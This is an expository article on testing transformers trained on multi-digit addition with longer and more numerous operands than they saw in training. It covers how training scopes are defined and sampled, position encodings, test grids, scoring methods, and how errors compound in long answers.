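# Testing trained models on more and longer operands than they were trained on

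## Operands, digits and tests outside the training range

Neural networks can learn arithmetic from worked examples alone. Researchers generate problems up to a certain size, train a model on them, and test it on larger ones to see whether what it learned carries over. The models are mostly transformers, like today's large language models, but they tend to be far smaller, and many start from random weights, with no prior training on text.

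In a typical experiment, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with 1 to 10 digits each, then tested it on larger sums, including sums of 13 numbers with 13 digits each (*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*).

A problem's operands are the numbers it combines. The operand count is the number of operands, and the operand length is the number of digits in an operand. The training scope is the stated set of counts and lengths from which the training problems come, together with how often each occurs. A test problem is inside the range if its operand count and all its operand lengths fall within that scope, and outside if any of them does not (papers usually write "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution"). Length generalisation means answering correctly on inputs longer than any in training.

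Researchers train neural networks to add in order to study the networks, since a pocket calculator already adds better. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives the practical reason that a modest model can learn addition from scratch on a small budget, yet large commercial models of the time still failed on very long numbers unless they could run code. Arithmetic is also unusually well suited to testing models on longer inputs than they were trained on. A few lines of code can generate any number of problems of any size, with correct answers, so the experimenter controls exactly what the training set contains. The rule for adding also stays the same as the numbers grow, so a 13-digit sum is a 10-digit sum with three more columns, whereas a longer legal question or story differs from a shorter one in many ways besides length.

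### How a transformer answers "57+48="

A transformer works on tokens, the units into which software cuts its input. In most arithmetic experiments every digit is one token, and so are the plus and equals signs, which makes "57+48=" a sequence of six. From these six the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. If training went well, nearly all of the probability falls on "1". That token joins the sequence, the model runs again on "57+48=1" and produces "0", then "5", then a marker that ends the answer. This is next-token prediction, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the steps:

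$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the correct token at each step. This procedure includes no rule for addition, so whatever rule the model learns has to come from the many correct sums in its training sequences.

The rule that schools teach runs from right to left. In 57+48 the units give 7+8=15: write 5, carry 1. The tens give 5+4+1=10: write 0, carry 1. The last carry becomes the leading digit, and the answer is 105. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits in column $i$, counted from the right, and $c_i$ is the carry coming in, then

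$$s_i=(a_i+b_i+c_i)\bmod 10,\qquad c_{i+1}=\left\lfloor\frac{a_i+b_i+c_i}{10}\right\rfloor$$

These two formulas hold in every column, however long the operands are. With two operands the carry is never more than 1, but with $m$ operands added all at once it can reach $m-1$. Cho and colleagues train on at most ten operands, so the carries in their training problems never exceed 9, while adding thirteen operands can produce carries of up to 12.

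A transformer writes a sum from left to right, so it has to begin with the digit that the school method reaches last. That digit can depend on every other digit in the problem. For example, 57+42 is 99, but 57+43 is 100. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states two lemmas about this. A procedure that outputs the sum from the top digit down must have access to every digit of both operands before it writes anything, while one that works from the bottom up needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry. A common solution is therefore to write the answer in reverse, 501 in place of 105. Lee and colleagues reversed only the answer, while McLeish and colleagues also reversed the operands. On sums of up to three digits, Lee and colleagues' small model levelled off at just over 85% accuracy with the ordinary order, even after 10,000 examples.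 With reversed answers, it went from failure to perfect addition between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

Later work complicates that 2023 result. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a model of the same size on a million sums of four numbers between 0 and 999, and it learned the ordinary order faster than the reversed one. In both orders it learned the top digit first and the units digit last, the opposite of the school method. They attribute this to correlations in the data. A large leading digit in one operand makes a large leading digit in the sum more likely, which the model can learn at once. The units digit of one operand, taken alone, carries no information about the units digit of the sum, because the other three operands make every value equally likely. This experiment used more operands than Lee and colleagues' and a hundred times as much data,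 so both results can hold. Reversal evidently makes the column-by-column method available to a model but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the digits in that order, or learn the method at all.

Reversal also does little to help with more operands. To write the units digit of a 13-operand sum directly, the model has to combine thirteen digits in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed getting around such limits with a scratchpad, where the model writes intermediate results before its final answer. For 29+57, the model first writes that 9+7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2+5+1 gives 8 with a carry of 0, and finally the answer, 86. Each extra token adds a pass through the network, so the computation can grow with the problem, and later steps can use the intermediate values already written.

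Cho and colleagues' scratchpad for many operands is a running total. For 57+48+96 the model writes 000, 750, 501, 102, which are the totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 in reverse, padded with zeros to equal length. Each step adds one more operand to the last total, so the model only ever adds two numbers, the carry is always 0 or 1, and each digit depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens however long the list gets. The response still gets longer, from 132 tokens for the largest training problems, end marker included, to 224 for a sum of 13 numbers of 13 digits. Nothing in a scratchpad checks the step from one line to the next, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so an error in an early total will normally pass into all the later ones.

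### Position encoding

Attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, compares tokens by their content and ignores their order. Without order, 57+48 and 75+48 are the same collection of symbols, even though their sums are 105 and 123. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, therefore adds a second vector to each token's vector to mark the token's position in the sequence. Any signal that marks position is called a position encoding.

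The choice of positional encoding matters a good deal for longer inputs. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared the common encodings in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. An absolute encoding numbers the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. In its learned form, the model learns a separate vector for each position during training, so it has no learned vector for a position that never occurred there. Written without padding, a question with ten 10-digit operands takes up 110 tokens and one with thirteen 13-digit operands takes up 182, so much of the larger problem would fall in positions for which the model has no learned vectors.

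A relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens instead. Rotary encoding does this by turning each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its place, so that comparisons depend on distance. Nevermann and Gros (2026) call it the current industry standard in *Distance generalization in transformers*. But distances also change with problem size. The units digits of neighbouring 10-digit operands are 11 tokens apart, and those of neighbouring 13-digit operands are 14 apart. A transformer that generates text from left to right can work without any explicit position encoding, because each token draws only on the tokens before it, which lets the model recover their order. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests on longer inputs, models without explicit encoding matched or outperformed models with any of the standard encodings, and rotary encoding did poorly.

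Addition requires knowing each digit's place value, which determines the column it belongs in. McLeish and colleagues suspected that transformers have more trouble lining up the columns than adding the digits. They and Cho's group independently addressed this by giving digits of the same place value the same position number, a method called position coupling or Abacus embeddings.

A failure on long sums is therefore hard to interpret. The model may not have learned the rule for addition, or it may have learned the rule but be unable to find the right digits to apply it to. Nevermann and Gros tried to separate such causes with a copying task. They kept the input at 256 tokens, so that no position was new at test time, and changed only the distance between a passage and the place where the model had to repeat it. Training used distances from 15 to 25. Accuracy was high at those distances and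 dropped beyond them, fastest with rotary encoding. A change in the distance between related tokens is therefore enough to cause failure, even when every position is familiar.

### New problems, longer operands, more operands

Solving problems that were not in the training data can mean very different achievements, the most modest of which is solving new problems of the trained sizes. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and Lee and colleagues trained on about 10,000 of them, so a test on other pairs already rules out pure recall. In a harder test, they removed 500 of the numbers from training entirely. With reversed answers, accuracy on sums containing the missing numbers was still 100%. When they instead removed every number with a 5 in the units place, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%, still far above guessing. Recall could not explain success in Cho and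 colleagues' experiment either, because ten operands of ten digits can form more than 10^99 different sums and the training set held 500,000 examples.

Lee and colleagues trained a model on sums of up to 7 digits, and it could not add 8-digit numbers. Another of their models, trained only on 1-digit and 3-digit operands, could not add 2-digit ones, so the difficulty is with untrained lengths in general, not just longer ones. Using a scratchpad did not solve the problem. Given 8465+3541 after training on up to 3 digits, their model copied the first operand into its scratchpad as 8, 4, 6, recorded its length as three digits, and solved a 3-digit problem. Nye and colleagues got better results with larger, pretrained models, which they trained on 1 to 8 digits. On 9 and 10 digits, these models failed completely without a scratchpad, but with one, their accuracy rose steadily with model size.

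The sharp drop in accuracy seen in those old results on old models still appears in recent work. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained a small transformer with rotary encoding and a scratchpad on additions of 2-digit and 3-digit numbers. It solved 510 of 514 new problems of those sizes (99.22%), but none of the 486 problems with 4-digit operands.

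Length may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Kasliwal used the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older language model, which turns many 2-digit and 3-digit numbers into single tokens but cuts 4-digit numbers into irregular pieces. The longer operands were therefore also written in an unfamiliar notation. Kasliwal acknowledges this confound, which using one token per digit avoids. The scratchpad also split numbers into hundreds, tens and units, and no training operand had any thousands to split off. The results also come from a single training run. Still, nobody would have predicted the score of zero from the 99% alone.

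Adding more operands tests a different ability from making them longer. A longer operand adds columns to the sum, while an extra operand adds an entry to every column or, with a running total, one more round of two-number addition. The smallest network that Cho and colleagues trained handled additional operands but failed as soon as the operands got longer. A sum of 13 thirteen-digit numbers increases both the number of operands and their length, so a wrong answer does not show which change caused the error. Separating the two effects also requires sums of 13 ten-digit numbers and sums of 10 thirteen-digit numbers.

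Suppose a model scores 99% on new sums of 2 to 10 numbers of 1 to 10 digits. It may have learned to add column by column until the columns run out, or it may have learned a procedure that gives the same answers within the trained sizes but nonsense for anything larger. Testing inside the range can't distinguish the two procedures, because they give the same answers there. Lee and colleagues concluded that their own models had learned something of the limited kind, a mapping tied to the trained lengths, which is more than memorisation but less than a flexible algorithm. Other designs work beyond the trained sizes, and one by Cho and colleagues solves sums of 13 numbers of 13 digits. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which procedure a given model has learned, and how much, if anything, a score inside the range predicts about performance outside it.

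## Defining the training scope

Papers usually summarise a training scope by its largest sizes, such as ten operands of ten digits. These maxima show which problems could occur in training, but not how often each size did occur. Two training sets with the same maxima can produce one model that passes a test and another that fails it.

Cho and colleagues specify both the sizes and how often each one occurs. They write $\mathcal{S}_A(n,m)$ for a training set of additions with 2 to $m$ operands of at most $n$ digits each. To generate a problem, they first pick the operand count, with every number from 2 to $m$ equally likely. For half of the problems they then pick a length from 1 to $n$ separately for each operand, so a 2-digit number can stand next to a 9-digit one. For the other half they pick a single length and use it for all the operands. The digits come last: a 4-digit operand is equally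 likely to be any number from 1000 to 9999. The probability that a problem has $k$ operands with lengths $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_k$ is then

$$P(k,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_k)=\frac{1}{m-1}\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n^{k}}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E}{n}\right)$$

where $E$ is 1 if all the lengths are equal and 0 otherwise.

Cho's group uses a standard training set, $\mathcal{S}_A(10,10)$, of 500,000 problems, with 250,000 in each half. There are nine possible operand counts, so each half has about 27,800 problems with ten operands. In the equal-length half, a tenth of these, or about 2,800, are sums of ten 10-digit numbers. In the independent half, the chance that all ten lengths are 10 is one in ten billion, so the expected number of such problems is about 0.000003. "Up to ten operands of up to ten digits" would still correctly describe a training set with only independent lengths, even though it would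 need 90 billion problems to contain one sum of ten 10-digit numbers on average.

Only the independent half trains the model on operands of unequal length. Most of its problems are of medium size. Ten operands, for example, total 55 digits on average and rarely more than 75. The equal-length half covers the extremes, with about 2,800 problems for each of the 90 combinations of operand count and length. It also resembles the test problems, in which Cho's group gives all operands the same length.

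### Drawing numbers by value or by length

The simplest way to generate operands of up to ten digits is to pick whole numbers below 10^10 uniformly at random. About 90% of them will have ten digits and 9% will have nine, while a 1-digit number will turn up on average once in a billion draws. Both operands of a two-number sum will have ten digits about 81% of the time. A training set made this way consists almost entirely of problems at the upper edge of its scope.

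McLeish and colleagues use stratified sampling, so that every pair of operand lengths occurs equally often. They set a single maximum length for both operands. With a maximum of 20 digits there are 400 pairs of lengths, and they generate 20 million samples, so each pair gets about 50,000. Sums of two 20-digit numbers make up 0.25% of the set, compared with 81% if they had drawn the numbers uniformly from all those with up to 20 digits. They sample with replacement, and there are only about a hundred different sums of two 1-digit numbers, so each of these appears about 500 times.

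Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) show how much the choice can matter. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, they trained the language model T5 on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to 60 digits. They generated one training set by value. For the other, which they call balanced, they picked a length from 2 to 60 digits for each problem and gave it to both operands. They tested each model on new problems of both kinds. The model trained on the balanced set scored 100% on both tests. The model trained on the by-value set scored 100% on the by-value test and 1.4% on the balanced one, although no test problem exceeded the training maximum.

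The model failed because sampling by value rarely produces short numbers. Among 100,000 such pairs, about ten should have two numbers of 58 digits or fewer, and most likely none will have two of 57 or fewer. Only one in 59 balanced test problems has 60-digit operands, so a model that can add only 60-digit numbers would score roughly 1.4%. The scope's maximum length allowed all these shorter sums, but the training set contained almost none of them.

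The balanced set also had a gap, since it never combined operands of different lengths. About 18% of the by-value test problems combine them, and the model still solved those. Some gaps in a distribution evidently matter much less than others, and a training set's gaps can't be identified from the maximum sizes. The table compares the sampling rules for two operands of up to ten digits.

| Sampling rule | Both operands have 10 digits | Both have 5 digits or fewer | Lengths differ |
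|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform by value | 81% | 1 in 10 billion | 18% |
| One length from 2 to 10 for both operands (Nogueira and colleagues) | 11% | 44% | 0% |
| Every pair of lengths equally often (McLeish and colleagues) | 1% | 25% | 90% |
| Half independent lengths, half equal (Cho and colleagues) | 5.5% | 37.5% | 45% |

### Answer size and sequence length

Limits on the operands also limit the answers. Fujisawa and Kanai (2022), in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, defined the training scope by value, with both operands between 500 and 1500. They trained small networks from scratch on 40,000 such pairs, about 4% of those available, and tested them on pairs between 0 and 2500 in which at least one operand fell outside the training range. Their transformer gave correct answers only where the sum lay between 1000 and 3000, the smallest and largest sums possible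 within the training range.

The model could therefore produce the answer to a problem such as 200+1300, because 1500 is within the range of training answers even though 200 is smaller than any training operand. The answer to 2000+2400 is 4400, which is larger than any training answer. Every training answer had four digits, and all began with 1 or 2 except 3000, the answer to 1500+1500. Fujisawa and Kanai suggest that training did not encourage the model to predict numbers outside this range, since doing so never reduced its training error.

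The transformer failed on most problems whose answers fell in the familiar band. The band covers about 52% of the test area, but the model solved an average of 13.45% of the test problems over ten runs, equal to roughly a quarter of the problems in the band. The area where it succeeded also shifted with the seed. Even inside the training square, it solved 86% of new problems, so it had not fully mastered its own range. The experiment does show that a scope stated in digits can be too coarse. Numbers from 1501 to 2500 have four digits, like many of the training operands, so 2000+2400 would count as inside the range by operand length alone.

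The length of the token sequence also depends on the scope and on how the problems are formatted. Cho and colleagues add leading zeros to every number, in the question and in the running totals, until it is as long as the largest possible answer for that number of operands and digits. Ten operands of ten digits can add up to 99,999,999,990, so every number takes up 11 digits, and the sequence has 252 tokens, counting the question, the running totals and the end marker. With thirty operands of ten digits it has 793 tokens, and with ten operands of thirty digits it has 672. Tripling both the number of operands and their length to thirty makes the sequence about eight times as long, at 2,013 tokens, of which the model must write 1,023.

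Padding also changes how often the longest sequences occur in training. A sum of ten operands reaches the full 252 tokens if any operand has ten digits, because zeros pad the others to the same length. About 65% of the ten-operand problems in the independent half, or some 18,000, include a ten-digit operand. Sequences of the maximum length are therefore common in training, although problems with the most digits are rare. McLeish and colleagues use no padding, so the same operand lengths would give a different mix of sequence lengths in their format.

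### Scopes with a lower edge

A training scope can have a smallest problem size as well as a largest one. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes downward generalisation, which means correct answers on problems smaller than any in training, from upward generalisation, which means correct answers on problems larger than any in training.

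The term "4-digit addition" is ambiguous. It can mean that both operands have at most four digits (100 million ordered pairs), that at least one has exactly four digits and neither has more (99 million), or that both have exactly four (81 million). Xu's group trained small transformers with a learned absolute position encoding on 100,000 problems from each of the last two scopes.

With at least one 4-digit operand in every training problem, the model scored 100% on sums of 1, 2 and 3 digits and 0% on sums of 5 to 9 digits. Its answers to the longer sums were consistently wrong in the same way: the model ignored every digit above the fourth. Given 91234+15678, such a model answers 6912, the sum of 1234 and 5678. In symbols, training on $n$ digits had produced the function

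$$\hat f(a,b)=(a \bmod 10^n)+(b \bmod 10^n)$$

which equals $a+b$ as long as neither operand has more than $n$ digits. Xu and colleagues trace this to the training answers. The fifth digit of a sum of two 4-digit numbers is always 0 or 1, and all higher digits are 0, so the model never had to produce anything else in those places. They expect relative encodings and position coupling to allow upward generalisation in most cases, because the rule for a column is then the same wherever the column stands.

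When both training operands had exactly four digits, accuracy fell to 72.6% on 3-digit sums but, oddly, stayed at 100% on 1-digit and 2-digit sums. This model's training data never included a zero in the thousands column of either operand. The 18 million pairs that separate the two scopes affected accuracy, and calling both scopes "4-digit addition" would have hidden this effect.

Narrower scopes can cause worse failures. If both operands have four digits and begin with 6 or more, every sum carries into the fifth column. Xu and colleagues argue that a model trained only on such sums would also write a 1 in the fifth place of all shorter sums, because its training included no case without that carry. In contrast, training on 4-digit and 5-digit problems together went more smoothly than training on 5-digit problems alone, because the 4-digit problems supply the cases in which the top column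 is empty.

### Blocks held out inside the range

Experimenters can also exclude pairs of operands from the middle of the training scope. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) used numbers from 0 to 127, written as seven binary digits. These form 16,384 ordered pairs, few enough to list completely. They trained a small transformer on three quarters of the pairs and tested it on the remaining 4,096, which they chose in three ways. One test set was a random sample. Another contained pairs with similar bit strings, those that differ in the fewest places from 1010101 and 0101010. The last contained all pairs with both operands from 32 to 95, the middle of the number range.

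Averaged over five runs, the model solved all of the random sample, all of the pairs with similar bits and 93.7% of the square on addition. On multiplication, it solved 98.9%, 97.5% and 94.3%, respectively. Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that the model converts the digits into an internal measure of magnitude and estimates the result from nearby values, as a regression would. Unlike a random test sample, which leaves training examples close to every test problem, the square removes a whole region of values from training.

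Removing the square also removes some bit patterns, because it consists of exactly those pairs in which each operand has 01 or 10 as its top two bits. But the remaining pairs still contain, for each column, every combination of two bits and an incoming carry, which is all that column-by-column addition requires. The drop is therefore some evidence that these models relied at least partly on another method. The usual random test did not reveal this, since accuracy on it was 100%. The drop was small, so most of what the models had learned did carry over to the square.

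### One training length or many

These experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and their models are small or old by today's standards. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, systematically compared three distributions of training lengths in more than 200,000 training runs. Their main task is simpler than multi-digit addition. The model receives a sequence of small whole numbers and has to give their sum modulo a fixed number $m$, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by $m$. For 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and $m=5$, the sum is 10 and the answer is 0. Each number is a single token, so there are no columns to align and no carries between them. "Length" here means the number of numbers in the sequence, which corresponds to operand count.

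For a maximum length $L$, their fixed distribution contains only sequences of length $L$, and their uniform distribution contains all lengths from 2 to $L$ equally often. Their short-to-long distribution includes all available sequences of one length before any longer ones, so the longest sequences in a training set can be much shorter than $L$. For example, there are 100 sequences of two numbers below 10, 1,000 of three and 10,000 of four, so a short-to-long set of 5,000 sequences contains none with more than four numbers, even if $L$ is 20.

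Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the smallest training set with which a model learns the task on lengths inside the training range. They counted a size as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs succeeded, using five seeds at each of three learning rates. Transformers needed fairly little data to learn a single fixed length but much more to learn many lengths at once. Further tests indicated that they were learning separate solutions for separate lengths, and that learning one length helped little with another and sometimes hurt. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a stored state at each step, reused what they had learned across lengths. Models that shared more across lengths inside the range tended to do better on lengths outside it.

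For a transformer, then, a wider scope can mean learning several tasks, even though the same rule applies throughout. It is uncertain how far this applies to multi-digit sums, because the task is different and the effect of a wider scope depends on the model's design. Cho and colleagues, who combine a scratchpad with position coupling, found that varying the training set from 20,000 to 10 million problems made no significant difference to their results. The smallest set contains only about 110 sums of ten 10-digit numbers.

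### What a paper has to state

A paper describes its training scope fully if a reader can calculate the expected number of training problems of any given size. For $\mathcal{S}_A(10,10)$, the paper must give the number of problems, the range of operand counts, the share of each count, and the rule for choosing lengths, including whether lengths within a problem are independent. If the experimenters draw numbers by value, the paper must give the limits as values. It must also say whether "$n$ digits" means at most $n$ digits, exactly $n$, or exactly $n$ in at least one operand, and list any numbers or regions the experimenters deliberately excluded.

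The description should also include the format, because two experiments with the same operands can differ in sequence length. The format covers how the text is split into tokens, the order of the digits, and any padding or scratchpad.

The size of the training set alone doesn't determine how often each problem appears in training. Cho and colleagues train on 500,000 problems for 50,000 steps, with 400 problems per step, so each problem appears about 40 times. McLeish and colleagues instead limit each addition model to 24 hours of training on one graphics processor. A reader needs to know whether the experimenters sampled with replacement, how many distinct problems resulted, and how many times training went through them. Both groups have published their code, so others can regenerate the data and count the problems of each size.

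## The test grid and its scores

Cho and colleagues test their models on sets $\mathcal{T}_A(n,m)$, which contain only sums of exactly $m$ operands with exactly $n$ digits each, whereas the training set $\mathcal{S}_A(n,m)$ contains sums of every size up to those limits. For example, $\mathcal{T}_A(2,3)$ can include 57+48+96 but not 57+48+9.

They generate 1,000 problems for every length from 1 to 30 combined with every count from 2 to 30. For each problem the model writes out its response, always taking the most probable next token, and the percentage of correct responses goes into a table. This table is the test grid. It has 30 lengths by 29 counts, which makes 870 cells and 870,000 problems. For a model trained on up to ten operands of up to ten digits, the cells fall into four blocks:

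| Block | Operand length | Operand count | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | 1–10 | 2–10 | 90 |
| More operands only | 1–10 | 11–30 | 200 |
| Longer operands only | 11–30 | 2–10 | 180 |
| More and longer operands | 11–30 | 11–30 | 400 |

The cells for the smallest problems test very little. There are at most 100 different sums of two single digits, so the 1,000 problems in $\mathcal{T}_A(1,2)$ must include repeats. The training set has about 3,000 sums of that size and almost certainly includes all of the different ones, so a model could get 100% in this cell by recall.

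An average over the whole grid is hard to interpret. A model that is perfect inside the training range and fails everywhere else averages 10%. A model that can also handle any number of operands, but not longer ones, averages 33%, and one that can handle longer operands, but not more of them, averages 31%. The last two models have opposite abilities but almost the same average, and the difference is clear only from the scores in individual cells.

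McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. One model correctly sorted 67% of the test lists when the numbers could have up to 30 digits, 21% when the lists could have up to 30 numbers, and 4% when both limits rose to 30. Longer lists were evidently harder for it than longer numbers, but a reader could not tell this from the 4% alone.

### Operands of unequal length

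Cho's grid provides no direct evidence about operands of unequal length. It has no cell for a 3-digit number plus a 28-digit number, for example, so a model could fail on every such sum and still have a perfect grid. A model that lined numbers up by their first digits instead of their last would get 57+48 right, but it would treat 57+4 as 57+40 and answer 97. Cho's format makes this particular mistake unlikely, since zeros pad the shorter number, and half of the training problems have independently chosen lengths.

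McLeish and colleagues test the addition of two numbers, with one axis for the length of each operand. Lengths from 1 to 100 give 10,000 cells. Sums of equally long numbers lie on the diagonal, which is only 1% of the grid, and most earlier papers reported only the diagonal. Even with just 100 problems per cell, testing one addition model on the full grid took about 66 hours of GPU time, compared with 24 hours for training it, though on a different type of GPU.

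### Distance bands

Ten thousand cells are too many to compare one by one, so experimenters also average over bands of cells at similar distances from the training range. McLeish and colleagues use three categories. The first contains problems up to the largest size in training, the second contains larger problems whose operands have at most 100 digits, and the third contains sums of two equally long numbers with 101 to 159 digits. They left unequal lengths out of this last category to limit the computation required.

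For a model trained on up to 20 digits, the middle category averages 21-digit sums together with 100-digit ones. The cells it includes also depend on the training scope. There are 9,900 for a model trained on up to 10 digits but 8,400 for one trained on up to 40, because more of the smaller problems fall inside the second model's training range. If these two models had the same average, the second model's would come from larger problems.

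In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use much narrower bands. They trained existing language models further on additions of up to $n$ digits, with $n$ between 6 and 30 depending on the model. Their near band has operands of $n+1$ and $n+2$ digits and their far band has $n+3$ and $n+4$, with 2,000 test problems in each. If $n$ is 20, "far" means 23 or 24 digits, which McLeish and colleagues would put in the same category as 100 digits. The far band is also a bigger step for some models than for others, because four extra digits make the longest training operands 67% longer if $n$ is 6 but only 13% longer if $n$ is 30.

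Even an average over two lengths can be ambiguous. One of Barman's models, trained on up to 6 digits, averaged 58% in the near band, which covers 7 and 8 digits. It could have scored 58% at both lengths, or answered nearly every problem correctly at 7 digits and about a sixth of them at 8. Barman and colleagues also plot accuracy at each length, which avoids this ambiguity.

### Exact match and per-digit accuracy

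These grids and bands all use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every output token is correct. The papers differ in what they count as output. For models with a scratchpad, Cho and colleagues include the running totals, so a response with the right final sum but one wrong digit in an earlier total is wrong. McLeish and colleagues, whose addition models write no scratchpad, compare the digits of the answer. Barman and colleagues read the answer as a whole number and compare it with the true sum. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) also require the marker that ends the answer, so a model that writes the correct sum and then keeps writing gets no credit.

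Per-digit accuracy is the share of output positions that are correct. If the right answer is 105 and the model writes 115, exact match is zero and per-digit accuracy is 67%. Padding can inflate the per-digit score. If three-digit sums are padded with zeros to twelve places, a model that writes only zeros gets at least nine of the twelve places right, or 75%, without solving any problem. Barman and colleagues avoid the score for this reason and because it can obscure errors that occur together.

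*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in small transformers whose design is so restricted that software can convert the trained models into readable Python code. On sums of two numbers with one or two digits each, the best baseline model got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of whole answers. Some of those tokens were padding, because the format has as many output positions as input positions and fills the unused ones with a marker that counts towards the score. For 57+48 there are five scored positions, which hold 1, 0, 5 and two markers. A model that always gets the two markers right can score 75% on such problems with only 58% of the actual digits correct. After changes to the training data and the model, per-token accuracy rose to 94.09% and exact match to 76.30%.

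Which of two models does better can depend on the choice of score. In McLeish's sorting experiment with both longer lists and longer numbers, a standard transformer sorted 4.48% of lists completely, while a looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times, sorted 2.60%. When the models only had to identify the smallest number, the looped transformer scored 68.51% and the standard one 49.73%.

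Exact match can also be too generous if the experimenter chooses which output to score. Kuo and colleagues also study looped transformers, whose predictions can change with every additional loop. Their main score counts a problem as solved if the prediction is right after any number of loops from 1 to $n+2$, where $n$ is the operand length. For 60-digit sums, the model gets 62 attempts, and the scoring uses the answer key to select a correct one if there is any. This is a reasonable test of whether the network ever reaches the right answer. They separately report accuracy with a stopping rule that doesn't use the key, and only that accuracy is comparable with the exact-match scores of ordinary transformers.

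### How errors add up in long answers

Exact match gets harder as answers get longer, even if the model is no worse at writing each token. If every token is correct with probability $p$, and errors are independent, a response of $T$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $p^T$. Cho's models have to write 1,023 tokens for a sum of 30 numbers of 30 digits. To get 90% of these responses right, a model needs

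$$p=0.9^{1/1023}\approx 0.9999$$

or about one error in 9,700 tokens. The table shows exact match at this and other levels of per-token accuracy, for three response lengths in Cho's format.

| Per-token accuracy | 10 operands of 10 digits (132 tokens) | 13 of 13 (224 tokens) | 30 of 30 (1,023 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 26.5% | 10.5% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 87.6% | 79.9% | 35.9% |
| 99.99% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 90.3% |
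| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

In the third row, accuracy declines from 98.7% at the edge of the training range to 90.3% in the far corner of the grid, although the model's per-token accuracy is the same in both places. A correct procedure with occasional random slips would produce a slow decline like this.

Small errors adding up over more digits can't explain a sudden collapse in accuracy. One of Barman's models, trained on up to 20 digits, scored 98.5% within that range and about 10% on operands of 23 and 24 digits. Something in the computation must have stopped working, because the answers are only a few digits longer, and the error rate per digit would have to jump from roughly 0.1% to about 9% to produce that drop.

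The wrong answers can help distinguish the two cases. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on additions of up to 40 digits and examined their errors on longer ones. With FIRE, a relative position encoding that learns how attention should depend on distance, and excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the errors at 100 digits were single-digit mistakes. With other encodings, the models systematically failed to find where the addition started or ended, and stopped too early. A per-digit score adds useful information here because an answer with one wrong digit in a hundred and an answer that breaks off halfway both score zero on exact match.

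### When errors are not independent

Errors in a running total are clearly not independent, but exact match depends only on whether a first error occurs. Without any assumption of independence, the probability of a perfect response is

$$P(\text{all correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(\text{token } t \text{ correct}\mid \text{all earlier tokens correct})$$

The product $p^T$ does not depend on what happens after the first mistake. Under exact match, that mistake already makes the answer wrong, so later errors cannot lower the score further. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models on sequential reasoning tasks of increasing depth, argues that $p^T$ overestimates accuracy because an error corrupts all the steps after it, but this does not follow for exact match.

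Clustered errors can make $p^T$ too low, because the same number of mistakes then falls in fewer responses. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that language models' error rate in reasoning was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. An average over all steps would include those that follow a mistake and so overstate the risk of a first error, though only slightly here, because there are few such steps.

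*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long chains of dependent calls to software services, reports a larger discrepancy. The model GPT-5.5 completed single segments 94.9% of the time on average. Multiplying that rate over a chain of twenty segments predicts 35%, but the model completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which does not check every intermediate result in a chain, whereas exact match on a full scratchpad does.

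The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, if the chance of a first mistake grows as the response gets longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested got fewer than half of the runs entirely right by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. When the researchers replaced the history of earlier turns with an error-free one, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, and inserting errors into the history lowered it further. Newer models that reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

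A per-token figure calculated from exact match therefore summarizes the exact-match score but doesn't measure how often the model gets a token wrong. To measure that, an experimenter has to give the model the correct earlier tokens and count errors at each position.

### The extension ratio

Papers often reduce a grid to one number, the extension ratio, which is the largest problem size a model solves at a stated accuracy divided by the largest size in its training. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the best model trained on up to 40 digits added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy, so the ratio was 2.5.

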